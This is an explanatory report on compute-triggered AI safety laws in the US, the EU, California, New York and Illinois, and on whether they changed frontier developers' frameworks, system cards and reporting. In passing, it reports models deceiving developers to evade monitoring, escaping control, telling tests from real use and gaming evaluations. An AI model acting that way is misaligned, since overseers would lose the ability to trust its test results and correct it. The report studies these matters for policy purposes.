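# Did compute-triggered legal duties change frontier AI developers' safety practice? The record from 2023 to 2026

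## What did the compute-triggered laws require, and when did each begin to bind?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Between October 2023 and July 2026, the US federal government, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each adopted rules that place safety duties on these companies. All five jurisdictions defined a frontier developer in roughly the same way, as a company that uses more than a set amount of computation to train one model. That amount is the compute threshold, and the duties triggered by crossing it are compute-triggered duties.

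Many companies above the threshold had safety practices before any law required them. They published safety frameworks (standing documents on how a company finds, tests for and limits catastrophic risks), released test results with new models and let outside groups run some tests. A legal duty may have led a developer to do something new, added a deadline and a penalty to an existing practice, or only led the developer to retitle an existing document. Telling these apart depends on exactly what each law required and from what date.

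### Training compute as a trigger

The unit of measurement is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model. One can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed which the training run achieves, and by the running time. Take an invented cluster of 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which runs at 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

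30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations

This falls just short of 10^26, the figure in all the American rules. If the developer then spends ten more days on the same cluster on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers, it adds about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, for a total of roughly 1.04 × 10^26. The model then becomes a "frontier model" under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, because the count covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The invented cluster would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25, which is ten times lower, on its tenth day.

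The worry is about what a model can do, but the laws count operations mostly because a developer can work out its compute budget before training starts, whereas its model's capabilities become clear only later. The drafters of the EU's AI Act acknowledged this in one of the explanatory passages at the head of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the passage, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Counting compute also spares small firms, because a training run of 10^26 operations is far too expensive for most companies. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

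Compute is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold today may match one that was above it two years ago. In the EU, the threshold creates a presumption that either side can depart from, as described below. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Under the same provision, the department is to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers can estimate compute before training, but outsiders cannot easily verify it, which makes it harder for them to tell who is covered.

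### The five sets of rules

The table draws on the legal texts. For the three states, these are SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the amended version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which began as Senate Bill 315.

| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Recipient of reports | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
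| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Report training activities, protection of the model and results of safety tests | Department of Commerce | None in the order itself | Signed 30 October 2023; Commerce had 90 days to start the reporting; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25; the Commission can also designate models | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
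| California SB 53 | More than 10^26; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send summaries of internal-use risk; protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California for frameworks and model reports; incidents within 72 hours; a disclosure statement every two years | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
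| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | As in California | As in California for frameworks and model reports; incidents within 72 hours; a yearly disclosure statement; a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

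As of October 2026, only the EU's and California's duties are in force. Any effect the New York and Illinois laws have had so far must come from developers anticipating them.

President Biden's executive order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from industry. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (its numerical parameters) and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The duty was only to report, so a company that ran no such tests had no results to hand over. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Its threshold remained in use, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure mirrors the order's.

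**The EU AI Act.** Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes such capabilities when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. A provider can contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, it must then show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The high-impact capabilities test remained after the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, and appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27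 July 2026.

Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires a provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art protocols, including documented adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It is the only one of the five sets of rules that directly requires a developer to test its model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties in addition to the lighter ones that apply to every general-purpose provider, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy.

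**California.** SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law's main requirement applies to large frontier developers, which must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing their approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using their models internally. They must review the framework at least yearly and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

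The statute leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis that members received before the vote, called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, and breaking it can now bring a civil penalty, where before it risked only embarrassment. A developer with a vague framework, however, has little to break. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, which is probably the best case for the design. Still, SB 53 cannot raise the standard of testing by itself, because it only holds a company to the standard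 that the company chose.

Each new model also needs a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer must give only a website, a contact, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Most leading developers already published a system card with each model, reporting its capabilities and safety tests. A system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

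Two of the law's other duties reach material that the public will not see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. And every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The definition is narrow. It covers:

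- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model escaping control, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An AI system that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody would therefore count only if it met the deception test.

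The California Legislature also protected employees who work on these risks when they report dangers or violations. It required large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

California's penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer", so a smaller company above 10^26 operations must publish and report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the clause if it doesn't. A large developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue risks at most $1 million per violation in California, compared with as much as $300 million under the AI Act.

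Much of this modesty came from bargaining. Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, yearly independent audits, and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments to SB 53 then removed audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency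 Regulation* (2025).

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as industry best practice, but complained that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. By the legislature's own account, much of the act was meant to formalise and spread an existing practice.

New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed after it passed. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill barred the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and carried fines of up to $30 million. To be covered, a model had to pass both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, whereas the final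 version adopts California's definitions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

The remaining text is close to SB 53, with some differences that could matter in practice. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts to run as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The framework must describe the developer's approach "in detail". A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose costs large developers will share, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California gave Cal OES no comparable power, and it dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation.

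**Illinois.** Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report on material deviations and internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

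The audit checks compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. It does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section. Because the developer again writes its own framework, the auditor will mostly check whether the company did what it wrote, and could pass a company whose framework promises little.

Several duties in the Illinois act begin on 1 January 2027, although summaries tend to stress 2028. Disclosure statements are due from that date, as are incident reports and model transparency reports, which have no date of their own and so start with the act. Only the framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise risk assessments made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require a framework. California's law does require one from the developers it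 covers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, reserved enforcement to the Attorney General, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the enacted law has the same arrangement and penalty amounts.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act is short, and phrases such as "state of the art" leave providers unsure what it requires. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework and to giving the AI Office a confidential safety report, called a Model Report, on each such model.

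Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code adds no legal duties to the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Only such a standard gives a formal presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign has the same Article 55 duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In effect, it must make its own case and wait for the Commission to assess it.

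Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in another way. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. This split is useful for a before-and-after comparison because Meta has had the same legal duties as its competitors since August 2025, but has not made the Code's more specific commitments.

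### Who is covered

The statutes define coverage precisely, but outsiders can't easily tell which companies SB 53 covers because few developers publish their training compute. Outsiders have to guess at chips, efficiency and running time. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total and is often the least visible stage. In the invented example above, ten days of it determined whether the model was covered. A careful reader who accepts only figures that developers have confirmed could conclude that the law covers no model, while an equally careful reader who accepts outside estimates could list most of the leading companies. They may also be counting different things, since one company can have several covered models, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a sufficiently large run.

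SB 53 creates no register of covered companies, so in practice companies identify themselves. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law in December 2025. Such a document is good evidence that the company considers itself covered, or at least thinks it prudent to act as if it were. But it doesn't show how much compute any model used, and a company that has said nothing may still be covered.

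Official lists should help. Article 52 of the AI Act, in the part reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, and each state must publish the names of the companies that have filed. These lists will still rest on what the companies declare, though false information carries a penalty.

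The same lack of public figures makes it hard to establish whether any developer has deliberately kept a model below a threshold. Training a model with fewer than 10^26 operations is weak evidence of this, since a company may have ordinary reasons to use less compute, such as cost or a better training method. Internal planning documents or a whistleblower's account would be persuasive evidence.

Splitting training into a large first run and a long second stage would not avoid any of these laws, because the compute count is cumulative. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is more likely to work. A company could keep a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in-house and release a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25. California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, so on a literal reading the small model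 would need none, although the company's framework and confidential summaries would still have to cover the large one. Avoidance is harder in the EU because the threshold is lower, the recitals to the Act count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, and the Commission can designate a model whatever its compute.

The largest companies probably have little incentive to do any of this. A developer that already writes a framework and a system card would avoid little work by staying under 10^26 operations, and it would lose the benefit of the extra training. The incentive is stronger for a company that publishes almost nothing, or for one that would face a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028.

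## What were developers already doing, and how can the law's effect be told apart from it?

The companies with the least reason to stay below a compute threshold had already promised much of what the laws later required. In July 2023, three months before the executive order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple did in July 2024.

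The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. Companies promised to red-team major new models, internally and with outside experts, for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. They promised to limit access to model weights to staff who need it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to publish a report with every significant new release, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results. The other commitments, such as watermarking and research into societal risks, have less to do with the compute-triggered laws.

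The 2023 White House commitments called for some third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The commitments also covered bias, privacy and the protection of children, while SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. A company that treated the law as a replacement for the commitments could therefore do less than before.

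### Safety frameworks and system cards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced safety frameworks that no government required. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024.

These frameworks work roughly as if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a framework should also commit the developer to pause if it can't put those safeguards in place.

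Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, if they hadn't already. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that the companies would state when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks inspired the Seoul commitments. An OpenAI vice-president welcomed them as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". The number of signatories later grew to 20.

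Practice on system cards was less settled. Stelling and colleagues left them out of their scoring partly because the cards vary in depth and detail even between models from the same company. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested after vetoing SB 1047, concluded that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. It suggested that policy could improve disclosure in areas including safety and security practices and testing before deployment. The report came out in June 2025, about three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

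### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scores all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what each had published by the end of 2024. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

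The average company met a little over half of the indicators (53.3% in the results section, 52% and 54% in two versions of the abstract). OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is unsurprising because doing so helps sell products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the risks listed in the commitments. They were also the only two to share non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

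Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other figures. The other five companies each scored 66.7% or less, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies had promised to publish for only one of the eight commitments. A company could have excellent security and good reasons not to disclose it. Companies could also score well without doing anything. They averaged 92.2% on watermarking audio and images, partly because those that make no such models passed automatically.

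The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The same problem arises with the laws, which mostly cover the companies that were already doing the most.

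Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check because the main promise was to publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported days after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of their commitments. This comes from the group's own press release, and a company could publish a framework and still fall short by its standard. Later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, with no published framework. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are presumably IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul and are not among the twelve companies that published.

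Mistral is the most useful of these cases because it did not publish a framework when the promise was voluntary, but later signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for one. Any framework it wrote after signing was plausibly a result of the legal regime.

The table lists both sets of scores beside each company's position on the Code. The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so only the rankings are worth comparing.

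| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | Signed |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 76.7% | 20% | Signed |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Signed |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Signed |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | Refused |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
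| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework published | Signed |

### How much of the Code was already in use

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice with what companies had already put in writing. For each measure under the 16 commitments in the draft's safety and security section, the researchers searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for relevant passages. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

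This is good evidence that most of the Code had precedents in the industry, but weaker evidence that most companies already complied. A passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it, and the researchers said that they were not judging legal compliance. A measure with precedents at five of more than a dozen companies could still have been new to most of the others. The final Code also differs from the third draft.

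Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on criteria that they note resemble some of the Code's provisions, so their scores give a better idea of which practices were rare. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on having a defined process for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model. Most companies also named two to four risk areas to monitor, usually chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control.

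Several other practices were almost absent from the frameworks:

- No company committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.
- No company had a central function coordinating all of its AI risk management, and only G42, an Emirati company, had a formal risk committee at management level.
- Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that they had not already identified, and the other three scored at most 10%.
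- Seven scored zero on internal audit of AI risk management.

Protection for employees who raise concerns was uneven. Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI scored at least 75% on it, while most of the others had little or nothing in their frameworks, though they may have had general whistleblower policies elsewhere. Even so, those companies probably had to do more to meet SB 53's requirement for an anonymous reporting channel than its requirement to publish a framework.

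### How strong the frameworks were before SB 53

Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low overall scores. The median was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. They marked each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

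The 18% score is measured against a benchmark that the researchers call aspirational, drawn from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies had shown to be possible. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Companies could have borrowed much of their governance from banking or aviation, so the low scores there look more like a choice than a technical limit. Analysing risk was harder for everyone, and even the best commitments combined score only 39%.

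The study has limits that matter for any later comparison. It scores written commitments, so a company's score can be much better or worse than its actual practices. It also checks only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The researchers disclose that they work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which came third. Other assessments rank companies differently. This study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but the AI Lab Watch scorecard gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it counts more than the text of the frameworks.

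The text is the right thing to measure when judging SB 53, though, because the law makes a large developer follow its own framework. Scores this low mean California had little to enforce in most frameworks on 1 January 2026. OpenAI's framework, for instance, leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept remaining risks. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta below it. It would be hard to show that a company had broken terms like these.

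### New, formalised or relabelled

A change in a developer's practice can be classed as new, formalised or relabelled. A practice is new if a legal duty led the developer to start it. It is formalised if the developer already did it and the law added a deadline, a required form, a recipient or a penalty. It is relabelled if the developer renamed or refiled it without changing its substance.

Suppose a developer has published a system card with each model since 2023, usually a few weeks after release. When SB 53 takes effect, the developer starts publishing the card on release day, which formalises an existing practice. It also adds a line stating that the card is its transparency report under California law, which is relabelling. Its one new practice is assessing the risks of its own staff using its models internally, which it begins because the law requires its framework to cover them.

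If the developer had been running those internal assessments for years, only the summary it now sends to Cal OES would be new, and the assessments would count as formalised. Each practice therefore has to be classified separately, because one document can contain all three kinds, and a company can produce a long new document without adopting any new practice.

A formalised practice can matter more than a new one if the voluntary version was unreliable, and the record of the White House and Seoul promises suggests that it often was. The law might also stop a developer from dropping a practice, which would look like no change. This is a real possibility because companies weakened some commitments when they revised their frameworks in 2025, but outsiders could see it only by comparing a covered company with a similar one that had no such duty.

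### What counts as evidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. If a practice appears in documents from 2024, a duty that began in 2026 did not create it. If a practice first appears after the duty began, that is much weaker evidence that the duty created it, because the practice may have existed unseen. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to securing model weights. A company that Wang and colleagues scored zero could publish a description in January 2026 of controls it had used for years. The public would gain useful information, but security would not have improved.

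The timing of a change is stronger evidence of a law's effect when the change matches a detail specific to that law. A developer that starts reporting incidents within 15 days is probably following California's law, since New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours. A developer that sends Cal OES quarterly summaries of internal-use risks is almost certainly doing so because of California's law.

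A company's own explanation also helps, but companies have reasons to shade it either way. One that wants to look responsible may present a legal requirement as its own idea, and one that is lobbying against a law may blame it for work it would have done anyway. Statements against a company's own interest deserve more weight, such as an admission that it didn't run a certain test until a regulator required it. A document that merely cites a statute is weak evidence of the law's effect. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 exists because of a law, but Stelling and colleagues scored the older Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they found it more comprehensive.

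The best evidence would come from comparing covered developers with uncovered ones. Covered companies are bigger and started from a higher level, so the comparison should be of how much each group changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covered companies rise from 70% to 80% on some measure of safety practice after a law begins, while uncovered companies rise from 40% to 47%. The law's estimated effect is the 10-point gain at covered companies minus the 7 points that uncovered companies gained without it, or 3 points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and with so few companies the estimate would be very rough.

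Comparison groups are hard to find. Companies such as Cohere, G42 and Naver publish frameworks and may well be below 10^26 operations, but outsiders can't confirm this. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, offers a clearer comparison. A difference between Meta and the signatories would be some evidence of the Code's effect, but little evidence of the AI Act's, because the Act binds them all.

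### What else could explain a change

The largest complication is that the models kept getting better. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Voluntary frameworks are supposed to produce this response, so the timing alone does not show that the AI Act caused it, even though the EU's duties began the same year. More testing for dangerous capabilities in 2026 would also be weak evidence of a legal effect, because a sensible developer tests more as its models become more dangerous. Changes in who receives a report, or when, are less open to this explanation.

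Better models also make test results harder to compare over time, so a developer could run more tests than before and learn less from them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The law's effect is also hard to isolate because several possible causes arrived in the same year. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. The deadline for the Seoul promise fell in February, the EU's duties began in August, and Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September. Any of the three could explain a given revision, and some revisions probably had more than one cause. From 2027, the New York and Illinois laws will make the causes harder to separate because their requirements for frameworks and model reports are so close to California's.

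Companies also tend to act before a law binds them. A developer that knows in September what it must publish in January has good reason to start early, so comparing December with January would understate the law's effect. An earlier baseline helps, but the comparison then includes more of the growth in capabilities. Early action also weakens the scores of the twelve frameworks as a baseline. xAI's score is for a version from August 2025, a month after the Commission published the Code, so it may already reflect some response to regulation. For SB 53, the best available compromise is probably to look at practice in both mid-2025 and at the end of the year.

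Finally, companies influenced what the laws require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks, governments at Seoul asked other companies to do the same, and legislators in Brussels and Sacramento then made frameworks part of the law. The mapping study was meant to inform discussion between regulators and developers while the Code was still a draft, by showing which measures already had precedents at companies. This is a reasonable way to write workable rules, but it means we would expect a close match between the law and a leading company's behaviour even if the law had no effect on that company. The better places to look for the law's effect are companies that had done less, such as xAI and Mistral, and practices that even the leaders lacked.

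## Did the 2023 US executive order change anything before it was revoked?

Before October 2023, neither American law nor the voluntary White House commitments required developers to tell the government that they were about to train a very large model. Executive Order 14110 introduced that duty, along with a duty to report safety-test results. The Commerce Department sent out its first survey in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order less than a year later, before Commerce had set up regular reporting.

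### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, "on an ongoing basis", from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control. Adding safeguards did not take a model outside the definition.

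The order directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for which models were covered, and it set compute thresholds to apply until then. The threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because such models are much smaller and could still help someone design a pathogen.

Companies above either threshold had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from physical and cyber threats. They also had to report how they protected the model weights, who owned and held them, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response to those results.

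Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold covered clusters with fast networking between the machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The hypothetical cluster of 30,000 chips described earlier has a maximum of only 3 × 10^19 operations a second, so its owner would not have had to report it. The owner would still have had to report a plan to train a model on it for 100 days.

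The order relied mainly on the Defense Production Act but didn't identify a specific authority in it, as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) pointed out. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys defence-related industries, later cited section 705 of the act in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

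This is a power to ask questions, so it suited a reporting duty but would have been a much weaker basis for ordering a company to run a test or delay a release. It also gave the reporting a second purpose. Besides learning whether models were safe and reliable enough for military equipment, BIS wanted to know whether the government should stimulate their development. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* noted that the answers could lead to government funding.

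### What Commerce collected

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The survey seems to have been a single round of questions, and BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called it a "pilot survey". However, a statement by Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, suggests a continuing duty. She said that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

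Companies did report under the order, according to the government. In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports. By October, its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that companies "have notified" Commerce of their red-team results, training plans and large clusters. Both documents came from an administration that wanted to show its order was working, and neither names a company or gives the number of reports.

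A later document is more persuasive, though only on whether the survey took place. In 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed routine paperwork to renew its authority to run industry surveys. The filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys BIS had conducted, beside others on influenza vaccines and older types of computer chip. The new administration had no obvious reason to exaggerate its predecessor's work.

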